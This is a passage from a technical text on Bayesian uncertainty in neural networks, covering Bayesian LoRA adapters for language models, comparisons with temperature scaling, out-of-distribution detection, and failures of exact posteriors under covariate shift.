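The largest network with a fitted posterior so far was the 773-million-parameter language model that Shen and colleagues trained with IVON. The models people now fine-tune usually have several billion weights. For a model with seven billion weights, an independent Gaussian needs another seven billion numbers for the standard deviations, and a full covariance matrix would have 49 quintillion entries. Ten separately fine-tuned copies take 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is infeasible at this size, given how much computation it needed for a 20-layer image network.

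Most people don't fine-tune all the weights anyway. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has n rows and d columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is a small number called the rank. With n = d = 3,584 and r = 8, W₀ has 12.8 million entries, while A and B have 57,344 between them. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained model. A Bayesian adapter has a distribution over A and B, or over part of them, and averages the predictions:

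p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, A, B) p(A, B | D) dA dB

D is now the fine-tuning data, and W₀ is a constant.

Nearly all the experiments use multiple-choice questions. The researchers take the model's scores for the answer letters, rescale them into probabilities that add up to one, and treat these as the output of an ordinary classifier.

### Four ways to make an adapter random

In *BaRA*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Bayesian versions of LoRA differ mainly in which parts of the adapter are random. The table compares four of these versions at rank 8.

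| Method | Random part | When it is fitted | Extra trained numbers, model of 7 to 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | A and B | After training | None |
| BLoB | A | During training | About 2 million |
| ScalaBL | 8 scale factors per layer | During training | About 1,000 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | A | After training | One noise level |

Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the linearised Laplace approximation to the weights of a trained adapter. It uses Kronecker factors to represent correlations within a layer. The factor for the inputs of A is a d × d matrix, which at d = 3,584 has as many entries as W₀, so Yang and colleagues compress the factors further. Prediction is also slow, because the method has to backpropagate through the model for every test question to find how the scores depend on the adapter.

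BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, also from 2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to A and leaves B as ordinary trained weights. The two-weight network y = uvx suggests that keeping B deterministic can be harmless. If u stays at its trained value of 0.97 and only v is random, the slope has a mean of 0.95 and a variance of 0.05, compared with 0.93 and 0.05 under the exact posterior. An independent Gaussian over both weights gave a variance of 0.09.

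ScalaBL puts the randomness between the two matrices. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, write the adapted weights as

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

The product BA is a sum of r simple matrices, one for each column of B and matching row of A, and the vector s scales each of them. A Gaussian over s needs only r means and r standard deviations per layer. With r = 8, the posterior covers only the scales of eight fixed matrices. Having so few parameters made it possible to apply the method to a model with 32 billion weights, while earlier work on Bayesian adapters had stopped at 7 billion. A newer method, DALorRA, replaces the scale factors with on-off switches and learns a probability for each. It added 520 parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large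 Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*).

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) turns a trained adapter into a distribution by adding noise to it. A singular value decomposition of B first separates the adapter into components that act in perpendicular output directions. The method then adds Gaussian noise to A, scaled to have the same size in each direction. The only remaining parameter is the overall noise level, which determines the width of the distribution. A binary search sets it to the largest value that keeps the NLL on a reference data set within a small, user-chosen tolerance of its original value.

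### Bayesian-LoRA

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both A and B random without giving each entry its own standard deviation. It attaches a small random matrix U to each, which is 9 by 9 in the main experiments to match the adapter's rank. Learned projections expand a draw of U to the size of A or B, and the method then adds a little more noise. A normalizing flow (an invertible function with trainable parameters) reshapes U's distribution, so U need not be Gaussian. The method adds 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million and takes about 1.2 times as long to train.

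Lin and colleagues claim that Bayesian-LoRA reduces ECE by up to 84% and NLL by up to 76%. The ECE figure comes from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the smaller of two training sets for WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses which of two words fills a blank. Plain LoRA with weight decay gave an ECE of 0.308, and Bayesian-LoRA gave 0.049. The NLL figure matches their results on mathematical reasoning with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where NLL fell from 2.165 to 0.513. Both best-case figures compare Bayesian-LoRA with an adapter whose confidence had not been corrected.

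Their own results for temperature scaling make the gains look smaller.

| Data set | ECE, plain LoRA | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Bayesian-LoRA | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.049 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
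| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.057 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

ARC and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages. Bayesian-LoRA beats temperature scaling on both measures only on the last two data sets. On the other four, each method does better on one measure. NLL also partly reflects accuracy, which Bayesian-LoRA raised on every data set and temperature scaling cannot change.

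The randomness seems to cause the improvement over plain LoRA. When Lin and colleagues shrank the distribution almost to a point on OpenBookQA and removed the flow, the results matched plain LoRA, with an ECE of 0.098 and an NLL of 0.70. Bayesian-LoRA's clearest advantage over temperature scaling came when they trained on OpenBookQA and tested on university-level subjects. It had the lower ECE on computer science, health and law (0.165 against 0.227 on law), but temperature scaling did better on engineering.

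### The Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Temperature scaling was also hard to beat in a broader test from June 2026, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine methods in one code base. The study used Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and vision-language versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion. By default, each method trained a rank-8 adapter for 5,000 steps with four examples per step. Methods that average over draws used 10 draws, and the results are means over four random seeds. Four of the five authors had also developed ScalaBL, so a finding that a simpler method often does as well counts against their own earlier work.

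They first checked whether fine-tuning made much difference on the usual data sets. On ARC-Challenge, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They report similarly small gains on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. If the model already knows the answers, they argue, a Bayesian adapter is mostly a compute-intensive way to correct confidence. They therefore added data sets that leave more to learn. On one of these, SLAKE, where the model answers yes-or-no questions about radiology images, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 78.9% to 89.2%. On another, SymbolicRegressionQA, where the model has to match a plotted curve to its formula, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6%.

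On the three older science sets, temperature scaling did about as well as BLoB. Across five model sizes, BLoB had the lower NLL in 10 of the 15 comparisons and temperature scaling in four, including all three at 14 billion parameters, with one tie. On OpenBookQA with the 8-billion model, BLoB and temperature scaling both had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.056 for plain LoRA and 0.026 for ScalaBL. With only 500 test questions, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.2 percentage points, so the ECE difference of 0.007 between ScalaBL and temperature scaling means little.

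The next table gives the NLL of the 8-billion-parameter models on four other data sets. MathVerse consists of mathematical questions about diagrams, and fine-tuning hardly raised accuracy on it.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | SLAKE | SymbolicRegressionQA | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.833 | 0.980 | 0.092 | 4.757 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.277 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 1.136 |
| Ensemble of 10 adapters | 0.640 | 0.716 | 0.132 | 1.849 |
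| Laplace-LoRA | 0.853 | 0.320 | 0.093 | 1.107 |
| BLoB | 0.258 | 0.276 | 0.102 | 1.218 |
| ScalaBL | 0.264 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 1.072 |
| TFB | 0.578 | 0.582 | 0.091 | 3.180 |

Temperature scaling is within 0.07 of the best result in every column, including the two where fine-tuning made a large difference. So easy data sets only partly explain why a single fitted number does so well. The test questions also resemble the held-out questions used to fit the temperature, which is the situation temperature scaling is meant for.

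Laplace-LoRA performed erratically. On ARC-Challenge it answered 88% of questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.429, so most of its calibration error must have come from underconfidence. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, and a prior tuned for other models may have been too wide for the ones they tested.

### Gains that fade with more training data

WinoGrande has nested training sets of different sizes and a shared test set, so an experiment can vary only the amount of training data. These are the NLLs for Qwen3-8B.

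| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 3.030 | 2.614 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
| Ensemble of 10 adapters | 2.540 | 1.803 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.390 |
| TFB | 2.060 | 1.867 | 0.993 | 0.361 |

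The Bayesian methods beat plain LoRA by a wide margin on the small training sets, and the methods perform similarly on the largest. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adaptation is most useful when training data are scarce. This holds against plain LoRA, but temperature scaling had the lowest NLL of any method with 160 and 640 examples. With 160, BLoB and ScalaBL had a worse NLL than the 0.693 that comes from giving each of two answers a 50% probability, because they were right about 74% of the time but too confident when wrong.

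However, temperature scaling had an unusual advantage here, because the held-out set for WinoGrande contained 30,164 labelled examples. Someone with only 160 training examples wouldn't have 30,000 more for calibration, and if they did, they would train on them. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it might do nearly as well with a hundred examples, but the experiment doesn't show this.

The fixed number of steps also exaggerates the effect of data size. At four examples per step, 5,000 steps go through the smallest set 125 times and the largest about twice. Plain LoRA's very poor NLL with 160 examples therefore comes partly from training for far too long, which a user could avoid by stopping earlier.

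Long training may also explain TFB's poor results. The benchmark used the training set as the reference data for TFB's noise search, with a tolerance of 0.3%. If an adapter has memorised the training set and has an NLL of 0.01 on it, the search allows an increase of only 0.00003, which permits hardly any noise. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the same 640 examples, with Llama-3.1-8B, TFB had an NLL of 0.59 and BLoB had 0.58.

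### Noisy scans and choosing what to label

Samplawski and colleagues expected clearer differences on inputs that training had not covered. They added Gaussian noise to the SLAKE test images, raising its standard deviation in steps from 1 to 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They ran each trained adapter ten times to average out the randomness of the noise. Accuracy fell and NLL rose for every method. At the strongest noise, plain LoRA still gave confident answers on the images it got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

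The measure used was the entropy of the predictions on misclassified images. High entropy on errors is desirable, but a model that predicted 50% for every image would score highest. Comparing this entropy with the entropy on correctly classified images would show whether the model is more uncertain when it is wrong.

A second test changed the form of the question between training and testing. The models learned to evaluate logic circuits drawn in text characters and were then tested on the same kind of problem written as formulas, or the reverse. All methods performed well when going from circuits to formulas but badly in the other direction.

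The Bayesian methods did best in active learning on SymbolicRegressionQA. Each run started with 10 labelled examples. In every round, the researchers trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 unlabelled examples and added the 10 highest-scoring ones. The score was the mutual information between the answer and the weights for methods with several draws, and the entropy of the prediction for the others. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better NLL than the single-adapter methods, and ScalaBL did especially well. Ensembles and TFB were also strong, but BLoB was only about as good as dropout, so good results on the older calibration tests didn't predict the order here.

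This supports a practical use for adapter posteriors, but the NLL after each round depends both on which examples a method chose and on how well the method copes with so few examples. Training the same model separately on each method's chosen examples would isolate the value of the choice. Temperature scaling is less attractive in this setting because it needs held-out labels, and the purpose of active learning is to need fewer labels.

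### Time and memory

An ordinary LoRA adapter adds no delay in use, because one can compute W₀ + BA once and store the result. Averaging over draws loses this advantage. In the benchmark, BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB, dropout and ensembles all needed 10 full passes through the model per prediction and were much slower than a single adapter, and none was clearly best. Zhang and colleagues timed BLoB at 1,058 seconds on a WinoGrande test that took plain LoRA 104 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured Bayesian-LoRA with four draws as taking 2.8 times as long as plain LoRA. All the variational methods can instead make a single pass with the average adapter, but the prediction is then no longer averaged over draws.

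Peak memory was nearly the same for all methods except Laplace-LoRA, because the draws run one after another. Laplace-LoRA needed far more, and its memory use rose steeply with model size. The similarity among the other methods somewhat weakens ScalaBL's main selling point, its small number of extra parameters. BLoB's two million extra parameters occupy only about 8.5 megabytes, while an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. In training, too, memory depends on more than the parameter count. Zhang and colleagues measured 7% to 14% more memory for BLoB than for plain LoRA, and about 20% more for their own method, which adds only 520 parameters.

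### Why the method papers report larger gains

Neither the ScalaBL paper by Samplawski and colleagues nor the DALorRA paper lists temperature scaling among the methods it compares. Zhang and colleagues report that DALorRA had the best or second-best ECE in nine of ten settings. On the small WinoGrande set, it reduced ECE from 0.170 for plain LoRA to 0.078. In the benchmark, which used the same training set but a different model, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.227 to 0.126, and BLoB reached 0.108. The DALorRA results alone don't show how much of the improvement temperature scaling would have achieved by fitting a single number.

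The familiar data sets make this worse. Where fine-tuning barely changes the answers, all methods have similar accuracy and differ mainly in overall confidence, so correcting overall confidence looks like good uncertainty estimation. A method that gives lower confidence to the answers more likely to be wrong would stand out more on accuracy-coverage curves. The benchmark also applied temperature scaling to the plain adapters but not to the Bayesian ones.

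The Bayesian methods sometimes improve the answers, which temperature scaling can't do. On MathVerse, ScalaBL answered 58.4% of the questions correctly and BLoB 56.9%, compared with 51.3% for plain LoRA. The test set has only 315 questions, so the size of this gain is uncertain. Samplawski and colleagues nonetheless recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set, and their results support this.

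There is much less evidence on free-form answers. Zhang and colleagues used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and measured confidence as the share of sampled responses that agreed exactly. The ECE was 0.045 for BLoB, 0.052 for DALorRA and 0.055 for TFB, again without a temperature-scaled baseline.

### Uncertainty in the frozen weights

A distribution over adapters treats the pretrained weights as certain. It captures uncertainty "in the full weight space", as Samplawski and colleagues write, only in the sense that each draw changes a full-sized matrix. In a layer with 3,584 outputs, BLoB's draws can move the output in only eight directions, which are fixed by the adapter matrix B. ScalaBL's draws vary only eight numbers to change a matrix of 12.8 million entries.

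Suppose a pretrained model has learned a false claim about a rare disease, and the fine-tuning set never mentions that disease. Every draw of the adapter builds on the same pretrained weights W₀. The draws may still differ on a question about the disease, but only along directions learned from other questions, so they may well agree on the wrong answer. The mutual information would then be low, and a user could mistake the agreement for a sign that the answer is right. An ensemble of adapters has the same problem because its members also share W₀.

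Pretraining uses so much text that it plausibly leaves little uncertainty about W₀ for grammar and common facts, but it probably leaves more for subjects that the text hardly covers. MathVerse may be such a case, since the model did poorly on it both before and after fine-tuning. BLoB's ECE there was 0.171 and ScalaBL's was 0.153, far better than plain LoRA's 0.439 but worse than the 0.097 from temperature scaling. These errors could also come from a poor approximation of the adapter posterior. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to fit the same kind of adapter to several separately pretrained models and measure how much their answers differ.

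## Inputs unlike the training data

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on inputs similar to their training data. In use, a network trained on photographs of skin lesions might receive a blurred photograph or a photograph of a teacup.

Neither "benign" nor "malignant" is right for the teacup, so we can only judge the network on whether it detects that the input is unfamiliar. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. They usually score each input by the network's confidence and report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, a badly calibrated network can still score well.

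The blurred lesion does have a right answer, so we can measure how far accuracy falls and whether confidence falls with it. Suppose accuracy drops from 90% on sharp photographs to 60% on blurred ones. If mean confidence also drops from 90% to 60%, the network is less useful but still calibrated on average. If mean confidence drops only to 85%, the network is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

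### Why confidence grows far from the data

In a ReLU network, every hidden unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its input. This divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the class scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Multiplying any input by a growing number δ moves it along a straight path. Because the regions are convex, the path can't re-enter a region it has left, so after a finite number of crossings it stays in one region. Each class score then changes linearly with δ. The score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

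Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, a condition they consider very weak. The theorem also shows why temperature scaling can't help. If a two-class network's score is 4δ, its confidence is 0.98 at δ = 1 and 0.9997 at δ = 2. If the score is divided by 2, the network still reaches those confidences, but at δ = 2 and δ = 4.

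Real images have a limited range of brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images. Most of the pixels in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tests must have been at full brightness by then, so the images were odd, though still valid.

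They also tried to fix the problem through training, by adding a loss term that penalised confidence on noise images and on the most confident image a search could find near each of them. The table shows the effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, noise training | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
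| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.948 | – | – |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 (other photographs) | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.852 |

The training worked on noise and on house numbers but did not help on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images. The theorem also held for the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network, which still reached 99.9% confidence on noise images, but at a median factor of 45.3 instead of 8.1.

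### What a Gaussian over the last layer changes

With a Gaussian distribution over the weights, both the score and its spread grow with distance. Under the linearised Laplace approximation, the probability is roughly sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8)), where m is the score and s is its standard deviation. For example, m and s might start at 4 and √10 and both grow in proportion to δ.

| δ | Score | Standard deviation | Confidence, fixed weights | Confidence, averaged |
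|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.982 | 0.858 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 0.9997 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 40 | 31.6 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

As δ grows further, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible and the confidence tends to sigmoid(4 / √(10π/8)), or about 0.88. Far from the data, each draw of the weights gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average is close to the share of draws that favour the first class. The exact share is 0.897, which the formula approximates as 0.88. The confidence would approach 0.5 only if the standard deviation were much larger than the score.

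Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that such a limit exists for two-class ReLU networks, and that a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough. The limit is at most

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean last-layer weights and λ is the variance in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest. If both are 1, the bound is 0.83. If the mean vector has length 10, the bound is 0.9999999, which is below 1 but of no practical use. The word "fixes" in the title therefore promises more than the theorem guarantees.

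A wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data but risks underconfidence on familiar inputs. The proof by Kristiadi and colleagues doesn't require the Gaussian to be a posterior. Any Gaussian with some variance in every direction would limit the confidence, so the theorem is stronger support for random weights than for Bayes' rule. For more than two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues rely on experiments.

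Changing a single network's architecture can also avoid the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. In ReLU networks, the extra class dominates the original classes in that region.

These theorems concern inputs extremely far from the training data. They are of little use for a photograph of a teacup, because its pixel values fall in the same range as those in a photograph of a lesion.

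### The near-exact posterior on unfamiliar images

In their 2021 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run, Izmailov and colleagues tested unfamiliar images using something close to the exact posterior. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used the averaged confidence to detect images from two other collections. For comparison, they quote results from two specialised detectors. ODIN adjusts the image and the softmax temperature before measuring confidence, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes.

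| Unfamiliar images | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

The posterior beat the ensemble on both collections, though only by 0.004 on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, which should be the easier case, the posterior misordered about one pair in eight, compared with about one in a hundred for the Mahalanobis detector. Hein and colleagues' single ordinary network had AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.850 on the same two collections. That network used a different architecture and was trained with data augmentation, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that near-exact inference adds little to detection.

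One likely reason is that confidence is also low for familiar but ambiguous images, such as a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog, so the score mixes these up with unfamiliar ones. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, make the same objection to total entropy. Measuring epistemic uncertainty separately should help in principle, but in experiments by Christensen and colleagues, aleatoric uncertainty often detected held-out classes better.

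### Corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differed from the training data. They measured accuracy and calibration separately. At the time, every Bayesian method in use on large networks was a rough approximation, and good results on shifted data counted as evidence for the Bayesian approach.

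Izmailov and colleagues used the same setup to test their Hamiltonian samples on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. Deep ensembles and Langevin sampling were consistently more robust than these near-exact posterior samples. At high intensities, even a single ordinary network was more accurate than the average of 720 posterior samples. With the strongest pixelation, the single network was 69% accurate and the posterior average 44%, although the posterior average was more than five percentage points better on clean images.

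The ECE results were mixed, so the loss of accuracy did not always come with worse calibration. This can happen because averaging over draws that disagree also lowers confidence.

They reproduced the problem in a small fully connected network on MNIST. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3 added to the images, a single ordinary network classified nearly 60% correctly and a single posterior draw only about 20%. Their first explanation was that each draw fits the training data worse than an ordinary network does, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. Sampling at a posterior temperature of 0.001, which keeps the draws close to the best-fitting weights, eliminated the difference in accuracy, but changing the width of the prior did not.

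Izmailov and colleagues conclude that if the posterior is less robust than its approximations, an approximate method may do well on corrupted images because it approximates the posterior badly.

### A pixel that is always black

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, a follow-up paper by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), gives a more specific cause. In MNIST, the pixels near the corners are black in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a "dead pixel" is always multiplied by zero during training, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. Each posterior draw therefore contains a random value for that weight, which does no harm unless a test image is bright at that pixel.

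Ordinary training with a weight penalty moves the same weight to zero, because nothing else in training affects it. The corner then has no effect on the trained network's output, whatever appears there. Without a penalty, the weight would stay at its random starting value, so the protection comes from the penalty rather than from using a single network.

A random weight can make a prediction less accurate as well as more uncertain. For example, let the output be a single ReLU unit, max(0, x + vz), where z is the brightness of a dead pixel and v has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose x = 1. During training z = 0, so every draw of v gives an output of 1. At test time, noise sets z to 3.

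| Model | Mean prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, v = 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Posterior average, ReLU unit | 1.76 | 2.1 |
| Posterior average, linear unit (x + vz) | 1.00 | 3.0 |

With a linear unit, positive and negative values of v cancel, so the mean stays right and only the uncertainty grows. That is a reasonable response to a pixel that never varied in training. A ReLU unit sets negative values to zero but keeps positive ones, so the mean shifts too. With a hundred dead pixels at brightness 3, the random contribution to the unit's input would have a standard deviation of 30, and the value of x would hardly matter.

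The linear case suggests linearised Laplace should largely avoid this failure. Izmailov and colleagues note that when a model is linear in its weights, the average prediction equals the prediction from the best-fitting weights. For a two-class linearised network, random weights on dead pixels can lower the confidence but can't change the label.

### Other constant patterns

Dead pixels would be easy to remove, but the same thing happens with any linear combination of inputs that is constant in training. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, and it affects predictions once noise makes the two pixels differ. Convolutional networks share weights across the image, so a dead pixel has no weight of its own. Izmailov and colleagues nevertheless prove a corresponding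 result for constant patterns within the small patches that the first filters cover.

This fits the pattern of failures. Noise breaks such dependencies between pixels and hurt the posterior average most, while shifting, rotating or shearing an image tends to preserve them and did less harm. A more direct test added noise to MNIST images along the directions in which the training images varied least. The posterior average lost accuracy, but the ordinary network was hardly affected. The two were similarly robust to noise along the directions in which the training images varied most.

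Results were less uniform for changes other than corruption. Among convolutional networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, the Bayesian ones were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than a single network. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs from another collection, STL-10, the Bayesian ones outperformed the single network but not the deep ensemble.

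The explanation also accounts for the ensemble's success. Its members are trained separately, each with a penalty that moves the irrelevant weights to zero, so their average ignores the same inputs. Dropout and SWAG also stay close to ordinary training. All these methods benefit under this kind of shift from leaving out some of the posterior's uncertainty.

In a very small training set, more combinations of inputs are constant by chance. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian neural networks can do worse than ordinarily trained ones in this case too, which counts against the usual advice to use Bayesian methods when data are scarce.

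### Changing the prior

The posterior follows correctly from its prior here, so the fault lies with the prior. An independent Gaussian expresses the belief that a corner pixel is as likely to matter as one in the centre, and no training image can correct that belief. The proposed remedy, called EmpCov, gives the first-layer weights the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the training inputs have variance σ², the prior variance is ασ² + ε. A weight on a dead pixel therefore has a prior variance of just ε. The prior looks at the inputs but not at their labels.

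EmpCov improved accuracy across nearly all the shifts for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles. However, the Bayesian network still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the convolutional network on MNIST needed a second special prior. Heavier-tailed priors didn't fix the problem, and a posterior temperature of 0.01 improved results on some kinds of noise but worsened them on other corruptions. Because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes so much computation, most of these tests used small networks and one chain of 100 iterations.

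The remedy may also make it harder to detect inputs unlike the training data. In the linear version of the example, the standard deviation of 3 flagged such an input. With ε = 0.0001 it falls to 0.03, so the prediction is stable but the input is no longer flagged. Ignoring the bright corner is right if dust on the lens caused it, but if the corner is bright because the image is not a digit at all, ignoring it discards useful evidence.

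### Why an exact posterior may not notice

D'Angelo and Henning argue that nothing in Bayes' rule makes a posterior uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model with only two hypotheses, which give different answers for every input. A few training examples are enough to rule out one of them, and the model is then certain everywhere, including on inputs unlike any it has seen. The posterior describes how answers depend on inputs but not which inputs are common.

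Uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs therefore has to come from the prior over functions, which the architecture and the weight prior determine together. To study it without approximation errors, they used infinitely wide networks, for which the posterior over functions is a Gaussian process with an exact formula. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated before training. After one noise-free observation at x, the variance at a new input x′ is

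k(x′, x′) − k(x, x′)² / k(x, x)

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs, so the variance returns to its prior value far from the data. The kernel of a ReLU network depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them. The next table compares the two for a training input of length 1. The RBF kernel has a length scale of 1, and the ReLU network has one hidden layer and no bias terms. Both kernels give a prior variance of 1 at the training input.

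| New input | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, ten times as long | 1.00 | 0 |
| At right angles, same length | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| At right angles, one tenth as long | 0.64 | 0.009 |

The ReLU network has no uncertainty about the first input, although that input is the furthest from the data, and almost none about the last. Its posterior is exact in every row. Adding constants and more training data would change the numbers, but the uncertainty still would not measure distance from the data.

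D'Angelo and Henning found such behaviour in exact calculations on a simple two-dimensional data set, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of ordinary width gave consistent results. Networks with other activation functions, such as the cosine, can behave more like the RBF kernel. But they see a trade-off, because a prior that helps a network generalise also makes it confident beyond its training data. If the prior encodes the assumption that mirroring a lesion doesn't change its diagnosis, the posterior will be confident about mirrored photographs it has never seen. That is usually desirable, but the same assumption would also apply to mirrored images of things other than lesions, such as a teacup.

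The argument convinces me that there is no general guarantee of detection. It doesn't show that Bayesian networks always fail at detection, and the AUROCs reported earlier are well above chance. But it does mean that a detection score, good or bad, is not evidence of how accurate the posterior is.

### Measuring distance directly

Some newer methods measure uncertainty by an input's distance from the training data. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, from 2020, measures how far an input's internal features lie from the centre of each class. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, from 2023, estimates how common such features were in training. Both need only one network and one pass per input. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg place these methods in the top tier for detection with little computation, but still call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty overall. These ratings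 are qualitative and based on published work, without new experiments.

Distance-based methods depend on the features the network has learned. If a network trained only on lesions has learned to respond to brown patches with irregular edges, a tea stain may produce the same features as a mole, so its distance from the training data will be small.

An input's distance from the training data can help a hospital decide to send the teacup photograph to a person, but it also doesn't give the probability that the network is right. For the blurred lesion, somebody still has to use labelled blurred photographs to measure how often the network is right at that distance. The 2026 tests of fine-tuned language models on noisy medical images and unfamiliar university subjects measured this more directly, and Bayesian methods didn't consistently outperform temperature scaling in them.

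## What calibration can mean when the answer depends on values

When a data set labels a lie told to spare a friend's feelings "wrong", the label, unlike a biopsy result, only records what people answered. If a network gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6, that could be the chance that most people answer "wrong", the share of some population that does, or the chance that the lie really is wrong. Each reading needs its own test of calibration, and a network that passes one test can badly fail another.

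### When people split 60/40

Suppose 60% of people give one answer to each of many moral questions, and 40% give the other. One network always assigns the more popular answer a probability of 0.6, and another always assigns it 1.0.

| Label used in the test | ECE of the network at 0.6 | ECE of the network at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer | 0.4 | 0 |
| The answer of one person chosen at random | 0 | 0.4 |

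Both networks are right every time when scored against majority labels, so the one that is 60% confident looks underconfident by 40 percentage points, although its probabilities match the shares exactly. Temperature scaling on these labels would push its 0.6 to 1.0, because the NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero.

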